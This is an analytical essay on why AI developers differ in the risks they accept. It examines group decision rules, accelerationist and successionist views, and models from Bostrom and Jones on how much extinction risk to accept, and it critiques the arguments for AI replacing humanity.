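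These calculations count only the companies. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three agents able to take a step favor it, while almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it would do harm. They suggest that a vote among everyone affected might be morally preferable. They also note that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because agents who thought the step was bad may never have developed the means to take it.

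In the extended model, that kind of selection would push the average *b* among developers above zero. Suppose the public's values are the reference view and developers' value differences average +0.5. A step worth −1 to the public then looks like −0.5 to a typical developer, and the chance that at least one of five takes it rises from 57.8% to about 84%. Sharing all their evidence would not remove the half-point difference. A group of developers could therefore act too often by the standard of the people affected, even when most of its members agree. Who should count as affected is a question for regulation.

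### When any one company can block

The results reverse if the step needs everyone's consent, because the company with the lowest judgment then decides. For a step with a *V\** of +1, the chance that at least one of five companies blocks it is 57.8%. After the companies share their evidence, the chance is 1.3% if they differed only by error and about 37% in the mixed group. It is still 57.8% if they differed only in values, since the company with the most cautious values then decides for all.

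Bostrom and colleagues illustrate blocking with a Norse myth. The goddess Hel promises to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except the giantess Þökk, so Baldr stays there. Bostrom and colleagues treat such cases as formally equivalent to the original curse with the sign reversed. But if Þökk preferred Baldr dead, she had made no mistake, and discussion with the others would not have freed him.

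A veto favours caution only if the action it blocks is the risky option. If a joint pause in development required all five companies to agree, the company least worried about the danger could block it. That company might also be the one to release a system alone when it doesn't need the others' consent, with the same values and no error in estimating the risk in either case.

### One approval or all

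Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compare these two rules in organisations in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. In a "polyarchy", a project goes ahead if either of two firms accepts it, while in a "hierarchy", two bureaus must both accept it. If each evaluator accepts a given project with probability *p*, the project passes with probability *p*(2 − *p*) in the polyarchy and *p*² in the hierarchy. The difference, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is positive unless the evaluators always or never accept it.

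If two evaluators each accept 70% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, requiring only one approval lets through 91% of the good projects and 36% of the bad ones. Requiring both approvals lets through 49% and 4%. Sah and Stiglitz note that a polyarchy (the one-approval rule) accepts more of both "no matter how one defines good and bad projects", provided that the evaluators are equally strict under both rules. Their result therefore doesn't depend on a shared *V\**. Alder and Cedar could define good and bad differently, and each would still find that the one-approval rule let through more projects it considered bad.

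They might disagree about which rule is better, though. If good and bad projects are equally common, the one-approval rule does better in this example as long as the harm from a bad project is less than about 1.3 times the benefit from a good one. Above that ratio, requiring both approvals does better. Companies that weigh harms differently can therefore favour different rules for the same projects and evaluators.

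The evaluators may also adjust to the rule. A firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will recheck its decision and that other firms have already rejected many of the projects it sees. Sah and Stiglitz show that in their model it therefore sets a higher bar than a bureau in a hierarchy would, and it is then no longer certain that the polyarchy accepts more good projects. But their model gives each project a single net benefit, whoever takes it on. If the first firm had rejected a project because of goals that only it held, the second would have no reason to be stricter.

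Csaszar and Eklund allow the members of a group to have different utilities. Each member judges a project by a utility that depends on the outcome, plus a random error, so their model also contains both values and mistakes. They calculate how likely each member is to approve, combine those probabilities under the group's rule, and find the utility function that would make a single person behave the same way. This function closely follows the lowest of the members' utilities at each outcome under unanimity, and the highest when one approval is enough. In both cases, the sum of the members' utilities also counts as an extra member's utility, which makes the function more extreme for outcomes that both members like or both dislike.

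In one example, member A's utility from an outcome *x* is 5 + *x* and member B's is −5 + 3*x*. They can take a bet that pays 10 or −10 with equal probability. The bet is as bad as a certain loss of 2.5 under the utility function derived for unanimity, but as good as a certain gain of 4.4 under the one derived for when one approval is enough. The bet is worth taking under the first function only if the chance of winning is at least 73%, and under the second only if it is at least 11%.

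On the same utilities, A alone would accept the bet at a 25% chance of winning and B alone at about 58%. The group thresholds of 73% under unanimity and 11% under the one-approval rule therefore appear more extreme than either member's, but they come from applying the group's derived function to the two possible payoffs. If A and B each evaluated the whole bet and then voted, unanimity would require B's 58% and a single approval would require A's 25%, apart from small random errors. At a 65% chance of winning, both members would almost certainly vote for a bet that the derived function for unanimity rejects. With either method, unanimity favours the stricter member and the one-approval rule favours the more permissive one, but the claim that a group goes beyond its most extreme member is less secure because it depends on the method.

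Csaszar and Eklund also find that larger groups become more averse to risk under unanimity and more inclined to take risks when one approval is enough. They show this for members with identical utilities, so the effect there comes from error alone, as in the original curse.

A company is itself a group that decides by such a rule, and competition can affect which rule it uses. Csaszar and Eklund model two firms that choose how much to produce under uncertain demand. Output is highest when both firms require only one member's approval. The firms would earn more if both required unanimity and produced less, but competition could push them toward the riskier rule.

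Members can also want opposite things. The paper's example is an academic department in which one faction wants to hire theoreticians and the other wants empiricists. If hiring requires unanimous approval, only candidates near the middle have much chance, and even the most acceptable of them gets approved only about 20% of the time. If one approval is enough, the department is most likely to hire from the two extremes and least likely to hire from the middle, so each faction ends up with the colleagues it least wanted.

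## Accelerationist and successionist values

Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm are invented, but people with influence over AI have defended views much like Birch's and Elm's. Accelerationism is the view that developers should build AI as fast as possible. Someone might hold it because they think the danger is small, as Birch does, or because, like Elm, they don't object to the outcome that others fear. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, at least if the AI is of the right kind. A person can hold either view without the other.

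### Effective accelerationism

The best-known accelerationist movement is effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces e/acc's public launch to a May 2022 tweet by Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and founder of a computer hardware company. Jezos and the also pseudonymous bayeslord (2022) set out the movement's reasoning most fully in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published that July.

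The notes start from the physical claim that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy and turn more of it into entropy, roughly disorder. Verdon and his co-author infer that the universe strongly favours futures in which matter does this well. They treat life, evolution and intelligence as successive products of this tendency. They add capitalism because markets move resources toward the organisations that use them best.

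From there they argue against control from above. They say that regulators see only part of a complex system and rely on models too simple to predict it. They also say that regulation reduces variety, which they consider essential to adaptation. They cite a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which states that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness within it. Fisher's theorem is about natural selection, and they extend it to companies and laws themselves.

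These are all claims about how the world works, and Alder could accept them and still refuse to release its system. Verdon and his co-author make a value claim when they write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". The existence of a tendency in physics doesn't show that anyone should help it along. A reader illustrated this in a comment under the notes by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer, explaining that the universe wills her death and describing at length how the nutrients in her body will feed younger living things.

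The authors' conclusion also requires the premise that a universe with more intelligence is better. They come close to stating it when they write that staying tied to the human form is counterproductive *if* one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe. Someone who doesn't seek that, or who seeks it only alongside human survival, has no reason to draw the same conclusion.

The notes also say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. Verdon counts himself among the movement's "post-humanists", who think consciousness must move to non-biological forms to spread to the stars. The authors never call for human extinction, but their stated values give little reason to prevent it if conscious machines would survive. A website promoting the movement went further and disclaimed any affinity for biological humans or even for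 the structure of the human mind.

### Growth for the sake of people

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, defends acceleration on different grounds. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he writes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that technology is the only lasting source of growth. His examples are benefits to people, such as vaccines, electric light and the Green Revolution in farming. He wants the human population to reach 50 billion or more because he regards people as the ultimate resource.

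He argues for developing AI quickly because he believes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", through deaths from disease, car crashes and other causes that AI could have prevented. He calls such deaths a form of murder. His argument combines a factual claim, that AI would prevent these deaths, with a demanding value judgment, that holding back a life-saving technology is as bad as killing.

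However, an argument that counts the lives lost to delay must also count those lost in a catastrophe. It favours speed only if a catastrophe is unlikely enough, so it depends on an estimate of *p*, the probability of catastrophe. Andreessen gives no figure. He does include the idea that technology threatens our future in a list headed "Lies", which suggests that he thinks the probability is low. He also professes a belief in risk and in "leaps into the unknown", so his threshold may be high as well. (A person could also agree that the danger is large and accept it for the sake of people now alive, a position that belongs with the question of whose lives count.)

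Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he says he took from Nick Land, an English philosopher whom many call the father of accelerationism. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes Land as embracing human extinction, while Andreessen writes that the machine works for us and may be the most pro-human thing there is. Both men think capitalism and technology drive each other, but they want opposite outcomes.

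The e/acc label covers a similar range. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and has invested in Verdon's company, objected on Twitter to a critic's account of the movement. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) reports his reply that technological optimism was at its core and that its members wanted "as much human abundance as possible". Tan's stated goal requires humans to survive, so he would have a reason to slow down if he came to believe that fast development would probably kill everyone. Verdon's stated goal would give him the same reason only if he thought that intelligence itself would die out too.

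Some of the disagreement between accelerationists and their opponents may therefore be about facts. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, an article critical of both movements, argues that e/acc and effective altruism have more or less identical visions of the future. If so, accelerationists and effective altruists who argue about the speed of AI mostly disagree about the chance of reaching a future they both want. This view fits Verdon better than Tan and Andreessen, whose ambitions centre on people, and it doesn't fit effective altruists who mainly want to protect people from AI.

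### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from 2025, asked him about succession to AI. Sutton answered with four premises:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
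2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans augmented by it.

Every premise is a prediction or a description, so a person who dreads succession could accept the argument. The premises can also be disputed on factual grounds. Sutton needs the first because a united humanity might decide to stop developing AI, but people have sometimes restricted a technology without agreeing on how to run the world. Microbiologists suspended recombinant DNA research in 1974, for example, although they were few and their moratorium was short. The fourth premise is also open to question, because the most intelligent people don't reliably hold the most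 power, which also depends on money, law and allies. Sutton could reply that the gap between a superintelligence and a person would be far larger than any gap between two people.

Sutton's conclusion is weaker than it first sounds, because a world run by augmented humans would satisfy it. Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that alternative. Alexander recounts that for about ten years after a computer defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects any similar period for AI to end before people can merge with machines. If he is right, Sutton's argument leads to a world run by AI alone.

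Andreessen denies the conclusion when he writes that people will always be the masters of technology. He and Sutton therefore disagree about a fact. If Andreessen changed his mind about it, the values in his manifesto would count against building such systems, at least until somebody could ensure they would serve people.

Even a sound argument that succession is inevitable wouldn't show that it is permissible. Everyone will die eventually, but that doesn't make killing acceptable. Inevitability can still affect a developer's decision, because it changes what would happen if the developer held back, as the threat from a careless rival did for Alder. But Sutton sets no date. A developer could believe that succession will happen at some point and still think it very important that it happen later, peacefully, or through a better kind of AI.

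### Accepting it and wanting it

Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, but he encouraged people to think positively about it, and that encouragement does express values. He said people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and success would be a triumph for science and the humanities. He also described what he called the point of view of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Designed minds could understand and alter their own workings, whereas living things copy themselves without understanding how they work. He thinks people should be proud of bringing about this transition.

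Sutton said it is "our choice" whether to regard AI systems as humanity's offspring or as strangers. Patel answered that kinship wouldn't settle the matter, because the Nazis were human too and people would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton responded that attitudes to succession have much to do with attitudes to change. He said people who think the world is in good condition will be suspicious of change, but he thinks its condition is "pretty bad".

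Under the formula for the risk threshold, a developer's rating of the world without advanced AI affects how much risk it will accept. Suppose a catastrophe is rated 0 and a world with successful AI is rated 20. A developer who rates the world without advanced AI at 19 stands to gain 1 or lose 19, so its threshold is 5%, the same as Alder's. A developer who rates that world at 16 stands to gain 4 or lose 16, so its threshold is 20%, the same as Cedar's. At a 10% risk, the second developer would proceed and the first would not, even if they agreed completely about how good success would be and how bad a catastrophe would be.

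Patel replied that dissatisfaction with the present doesn't justify every change. A Russian who wanted to be rid of the tsar, for example, had good reason to ask what would replace him. Patel would like to give AI systems sound values, as parents do with children whose lives they don't plan in detail. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to give them, and he warned against feeling entitled to the future because humans were here first. But he also said it was very important that change be voluntary rather than imposed on people. Taken seriously, that condition would rule out a lot, because a company that builds a successor without asking people has imposed it on them.

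Sutton went further in another interview. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, quotes him as saying that there is nothing sacred about humanity and that most species go extinct. If people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK" for humanity's time as the most interesting part of the universe to end. He was calling succession permissible under that condition, but he didn't say that the condition holds.

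Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly thinks succession would be good. Page and Elon Musk argued about the future of AI at Musk's birthday party in 2015, and Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in his book *Life 3.0* that Page had described digital life as "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Even if digital life is the natural next step, that doesn't support the value judgment that it is desirable. Both of Page's remarks come from other people's accounts, so his considered view may be more qualified.

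Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has built a campaign around the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to take over. In *Richard Sutton*, an episode of his podcast, he introduces a series about which futures are preferable and which are not, so he doesn't welcome every successor. In a 2025 talk he compared consciousness, by which he meant the capacity for experience and moral value, to a flame that humanity carries. He asked whether people should let AI take over if it could spread the flame much further and create kinds of bliss and value that humans could never imagine.

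His argument therefore requires the successor to meet at least two conditions: it must be conscious, and it must be a better carrier of value than humanity. A system that killed everyone and felt nothing would meet neither. Faggella and Alder could both call that outcome a catastrophe, but they would still disagree about a successor that met both conditions.

### How common successionism is

Two pieces of journalism have brought successionism to a wider public. In October 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* published an essay by the author David A. Price about "cheerful apocalyptics", as he called them. Price had been familiar with two camps, one confident that AI would serve human interests and the other afraid that it would kill everyone. The cheerful apocalyptics were a third camp, which saw no great problem with AI killing everyone. According to Landymore, Price quoted Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality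 pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, as saying that the few people who believe AI should displace humans hold positions of great influence.

Lanier knows the industry well, but he was giving his impression of it. The headline on Landymore's article, about "top" figures "secretly hoping" for extinction, also goes beyond the quotations in it. Sutton spoke openly and conditionally, and Landymore notes that Sutton doesn't run a large technology company or design its models.

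Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors that Faggella organised in New York in September 2025. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did staff of think tanks that influence American AI policy. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be all right if humans didn't survive. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on in the AI systems because human writing had helped train them.

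He was one person, and attendance doesn't show agreement. One speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told Carson this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. Other guests wanted to enhance humans or merge them with machines, and some didn't accept the successionist label.

Vox concludes that successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential, but part of its evidence is weak. It notes that Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", that Tan put "e/acc" in his social media profile, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me". These examples show sympathy with accelerationism rather than successionism, and Altman may only have been joking. Andreessen's manifesto rejects the idea that machines should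 rule. Neither Vox nor Landymore reports a survey, so the share of AI developers who hold successionist views remains unknown.

### Objections and replies

Vox's reporter objects to the idea that humanity should make way for something more valuable. She writes that value is "always value to someone" and doesn't come from a cosmic vantage point. People are valuable to themselves and to one another, she argues, and they needn't give that up because a different being would score higher on some universal scale.

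The objection tells against Sutton's appeal to the point of view of the universe and Verdon's appeal to its will, since the universe doesn't care what happens in it. It has less force against Faggella. If the successors were conscious, their lives would be valuable to them, and that would also be value to someone. The argument would then be about how to weigh their interests against those of humans. Somebody who thinks that interests count equally, whoever has them, might favour the successors if there were enough of them. (Whether such a judgment could be mistaken, or only different, bears on whether anyone should defer to it.)

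Another objection is that partiality, a special concern for one's own kind, is justified. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than people, are presumably conscious, and have hopes of their own. Alexander bets that even Page would side with humanity. He also says that calling a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people would be a very strange use of the word.

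A successionist could answer that the aliens are invaders, and that one may resist a murderer of any species. Alexander largely accepts this. He bases his case on rights to life, liberty and property rather than on species membership, and says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it didn't happen by force. A test of partiality alone would need a case without violence, such as one in which people gradually chose to have fewer children until no humans were left, while happy and conscious machines inherited the world. Someone who still objected would be expressing an attachment to humanity itself. Page might call that prejudice, but many people feel the same attachment to their families or cultures without thinking anyone else inferior.

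Verdon and his co-author answer partiality with an evolutionary argument. They write that humans would never have existed if every species among our ancestors had feared the branches that grew from it. Humans did benefit from those past successions, but they would be the species left behind in this one, and the argument doesn't show that a species left behind has any reason to welcome the succession.

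The successor might also lack consciousness. Alexander thinks that anything intelligent enough to outcompete humans might have to be conscious, or that only a few kinds of information processing might produce experience. In one future he describes, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about philosophy and make art that people couldn't follow. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He had thought the values of Page and e/acc were irreconcilable with those of Musk and the effective altruists, until he found that he could side with either camp depending on which future he imagined.

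The e/acc notes predict that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones, and conclude that nobody need fear them. They also suppose that consciousness emerges once intelligence passes a certain scale. Both claims matter a great deal to a successionist who values consciousness, but the notes offer no evidence for either.

One version of Elm counts replacement as a gain of 0.5 if the AI is conscious and a loss of 19 if it isn't. If Elm thinks consciousness is only 50% likely, replacement becomes an expected loss of 9.25. Its threshold is then about 9.8%, so it refuses at a 10% risk. Elm expects a gain from replacement only if it is more than about 97% sure that the AI would be conscious.

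Some critics try to explain why people hold the view instead of arguing against it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that it spreads because it relieves distress. Most people who work on advanced AI know the argument that humans might not stay in control of minds much more powerful than their own. They want to think of themselves as good, yet their work brings such minds closer. Many also feel sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, or want to be on the winning side of history. Successionism removes the conflict by treating the feared outcome as an achievement and the people building it as heroes.

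Kulveit mentions other beliefs that could give the same relief, such as that the risk isn't very high. On his account, then, the same discomfort could lead one developer to underestimate *p*, as Birch does, and another to stop seeing replacement as a loss, as Elm has.

Kulveit's explanation doesn't show that successionism is false, and he explicitly sets that question aside. One commenter on his post warned that explanations of this kind could discredit almost any belief. For instance, the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that worrying about AI catastrophe appeals to people partly because they feel they have a secret and important insight. That might be true of some people, but it wouldn't make the worry unfounded.

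Kulveit replied that he doesn't think most ideas spread by relieving tension. He singles out successionism because it doesn't help anyone predict events or solve practical problems, and because in ethics people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms he describes, though he cited no survey. His separate arguments against the view include that replacement would be irreversible and that most people want their children to inherit the future. He accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then treating it as support for whatever succession is likely to happen by default.

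Kulveit's explanation weakens one argument for successionism, that the people who know AI best seem drawn to it. If he is right, they also have the most to gain from believing it. But he offers no measurements, and another commenter doubted that successionists had ever felt the distress he describes, and thought it more likely that they had never considered the downsides. Kulveit's explanation predicts that the view will be most common among people close to the development of advanced AI, but so does the rival explanation that those people have thought about the subject longest. Counting believers in a survey therefore could not show which explanation is correct.

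## Risk tolerance and whose lives count

A developer can regard human extinction as a terrible loss and still accept a large risk of it. Suppose several companies agree that the people now alive would live another 40 years on average without advanced AI, and 160 years if a launch succeeded. They agree too on *p*, the probability that a launch would kill everyone. A company that simply adds up expected years of life launches if (1 − *p*) × 160 is more than 40, which is true whenever *p* is below 75%. Another company with the same factual beliefs may refuse at 60%. Most people would say the first company tolerates more risk, but that could mean at least three things.

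### Three meanings of risk tolerance

The second company may give more weight to lost years than to gained years. If it weights lost years three times as heavily, a catastrophe counts as a loss of 120 against a possible gain of 120, and the company's threshold is 50%. A company that gave lost years half the weight of gained years would have a threshold of about 86%. It might do so because it cares less about harm, or because it leaves some of the victims out of the count.

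Or the company may think that extra years matter less to people who already have many. Economists call this curvature, because a graph of a life's value against its length flattens out. If the value rises with the square root of the length, a 160-year life is worth twice as much as a 40-year life, instead of four times as much. The probability of success must then again exceed 50%.

A company could also value every year equally and still dislike gambling with them. The philosopher Lara Buchak built this attitude into a theory called risk-weighted expected utility. Take a gamble that gives the better of two outcomes with probability *q*. Its value is

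value of the worse outcome + *r*(*q*) × (value of the better outcome − value of the worse)

In standard expected utility theory, *r*(*q*) is *q*. Buchak lets *r* vary with a person's attitude to risk. A cautious company might use *q*², which gives a 50% chance of success a weight of only 0.25. A launch with that chance is then worth 0.25 × 160 = 40 years, the same as holding back, so the threshold is again 50%.

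All three cautious companies would launch at 49% and refuse at 51%, so these decisions wouldn't reveal which attitude each one has. Two variations on the case separate them. In one, success gives people 1,400 years instead of 160. In the other, success still gives 160 years, but the company must decide just before a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, everyone lives for 160 years whatever the company decided.

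| Company's attitude | Threshold if success gives 160 years | If success gives 1,400 years | If it gives 160 years, with the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up expected years | 75% | 97% | 75% |
| Counts lost years three times | 50% | 92% | 50% |
| Values a life by the square root of its length | 50% | 83% | 50% |
| Squares the chance of the better outcome | 50% | 83% | 68% |

The coin doesn't change the first three companies' decisions, because those decisions matter only if it lands tails. It changes the last company's decision because holding back no longer guarantees a known result, and the company valued that guarantee. Defenders of expected utility theory consider this change of mind irrational, while Buchak argues that it can be reasonable. The company's attitude is a value by the test of agreed facts, because the company would keep it even if everyone agreed on every probability.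 But if expected utility theory is right, the attitude is an error in reasoning.

The threshold formula used so far assumes the standard theory. Alder's threshold was 5%, but if Alder also squared the chance of success, it would refuse any risk above about 2.5%.

### Launch as risky surgery

Nick Bostrom (2026) uses the figure of 1,400 years in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to argue that high risks may be worth taking for the sake of people alive today. Bostrom, a co-author of the paper on the unilateralist's curse, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. He thinks a superintelligence that shared human goals could develop treatments that restore the old and sick to youthful health.

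His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People now alive can expect about 40 more years, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. If a successful launch held everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they could expect about 1,400. Launching raises life expectancy if

*p* < 1 − (years without) / (years with) = 1 − 40/1,400

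which is about 97%. The result depends heavily on the size of the gain. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

A developer can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but people go on dying in the meantime. The formulas in Bostrom's appendices give the best delay for any starting risk and rate of safety progress. These are the results for a system that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if launched today:

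| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay, no discounting | With a 3% discount rate | With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 29 years | none |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 15.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

The yearly falls in risk are relative, so a 10% fall takes a 50% risk to 45% after a year. Without discounting, there is no reason to wait if progress is very slow, and further waiting soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. The risk can still be large on the best launch date. If risk falls by 5% a year, that date comes after 8.8 years, and the launch has a 32% chance of killing everyone.

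Discounting means giving less weight to later years just because they are later. It shrinks the value of the centuries that a launch might add, so it usually favours waiting. But it can favour launching earlier if life after launch would be much better, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. At 5% progress, and with life twice as good after launch, discounting shortens the best delay from 8.5 years to 5.7.

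Concave utility, the curvature described earlier, makes the developer more careful. Bostrom uses a moderate curvature from health economics, under which doubling the length of a life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable. This lowers the limit on acceptable risk in the simplest model from 97% to about 93% and lengthens the delay from 5.7 years to about nine.

Bostrom thinks safety would improve fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers could study that system and use it in their work. In his more detailed models, the best plan is therefore often one he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

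The best launch date also varies from person to person. With the same 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, and no discounting, someone who can expect another 60 years would do best to wait nearly 13 years, while someone with ten years left should wait about four months. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Giving more weight to benefits for the worst off therefore tends to bring the date forward. He considers one version of this view that would delay it, which holds that living well past 70 adds little because a person has already had a full life. He rejects this version, since people may tire of old age only because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it.

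All these models take a person-affecting view, which counts benefits and harms to people who exist and ignores the loss of people who would otherwise come to exist. Bostrom says so at the start and leaves the alternative for later work. He also writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by driving development into secret military programmes or by becoming permanent.

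### Counting people who don't exist yet

Defenders of the person-affecting view can say that never being born deprives nobody. Extinction would then be bad because it would kill about eight billion people and frustrate their hopes, and the absence of later generations would add nothing to the harm. Opponents answer that, on this view, earlier generations should have risked humanity's whole future for a slim chance of immortality. In Bostrom's simplest model, a 3% chance of success is enough to justify the gamble.

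Counting future people changes the result dramatically. Suppose that humanity, if it survives, will have 1,000 more generations of the present size, each living for 80 years. For every person alive today, 80,000 future years are then at stake. Holding back is worth 40 + 80,000 years per living person, while success is worth 1,400 + 80,000, so the limit becomes

1 − 80,040 / 81,400 ≈ 1.7%

A developer who accepts this calculation would refuse a 10% risk, while one who counts only existing people would accept a 90% risk, even if the two agreed about every fact.

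The 1.7% figure assumes that AI would do nothing for later generations. If they would also live for 1,400 years, and the only choice is to launch now or never, the limit rises to about 94%. But a later launch would also benefit nearly all of them, so the developer would have a strong reason to wait. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would outweigh the loss from delay, even if everyone now alive died before the launch.

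Bostrom used to emphasise this side of the argument. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström notes that Bostrom still believes AI could cause human extinction. The calculations reach opposite conclusions mainly because they include different people.

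### Growth against extinction

A similar disagreement can arise over wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk faster economic growth would justify. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use the AI.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, measures the loss by what people will pay for safety. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption. With a 1% risk of death, another year of AI therefore brings an expected loss of 0.06 years' consumption (1% of 6) and a gain of 0.10. By this measure, society should continue until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, when the loss equals the gain.

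How soon society stops using AI depends on curvature, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones measures this with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, and society uses AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer, and accepts a total risk of about one in three. If gamma is 2, society stops after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher, and accepts a risk of 4%. If gamma is 3, the accepted risk is about 2%.

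Factual estimates of the risk still matter a great deal. If each year of AI carries a 2% risk instead of 1%, the first year's loss is 0.12 and its gain is 0.10, so society shouldn't use AI at all, whichever of the three curvatures it has. If a society with a gamma of 1 doubled its estimate of the yearly risk in this way, it would go from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none.

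Jones's second model has a single risk at the moment of adoption. Success raises growth from 2% to 10% a year and may also halve the death rate, which would raise the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years.

| Gamma | Highest acceptable risk for faster growth alone | For faster growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With a gamma of 2 or more, even infinite wealth would justify little risk, because there is a ceiling on how good consumption can make life. In Jones's figures for a gamma of 2, a year of life today has a value of 6 and the ceiling is 7. Ordinary growth would bring people closer to that ceiling anyway, so reaching infinite consumption immediately justifies a risk of only about 7%. The model sets no such ceiling on the value of longer lives. An extra year of life is the same kind of thing as a year lost to catastrophe,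 so doubling life expectancy can offset a large risk.

This helps explain why Bostrom reaches such high limits. He assumes that success would make lives 35 times as long and that the extra years would have only mildly diminishing value. A developer that expected AI to make people rich without extending their lives would have much less reason to gamble, even if it also cared only about people now alive.

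Greater concern for the future has mixed effects in Jones's model, as it did in the calculation with 1,000 generations. With a gamma of 2, giving later years more weight lowers the highest risk worth taking for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91%, because many future people would live longer and the population would grow. Jones's model doesn't include the option of waiting for a safer system, though he mentions that waiting may be best.

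After studying how much AI risk to accept, Jones (2025) considers how much to spend on reducing it in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* At the values governments usually put on a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the cases he models, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations count for nothing.

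Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They argue that counting future generations would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which democratic governments can't adopt as policy, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention. Two developers with thresholds of 2% and 75% could both support such spending, since both would rather launch a safer system.

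### Choosing the gamble for everyone

Häggström agrees that benefits should be weighed against risks, and that a superintelligence with human goals could greatly extend lives. He objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future people. Bostrom states that the paper takes only a person-affecting view, which Häggström calls a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion after giving it prominence. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and postponing the one that counts future people.

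Häggström also objects that Bostrom's models measure people's wellbeing and leave out most of what they want. He cares about future generations, for example, but the models don't count that concern. This is a serious problem even for someone who counts only existing people, because extinction would defeat the hopes many of them have for their descendants and for humanity. Häggström suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but Bostrom's models don't rest on people's answers to that question either.

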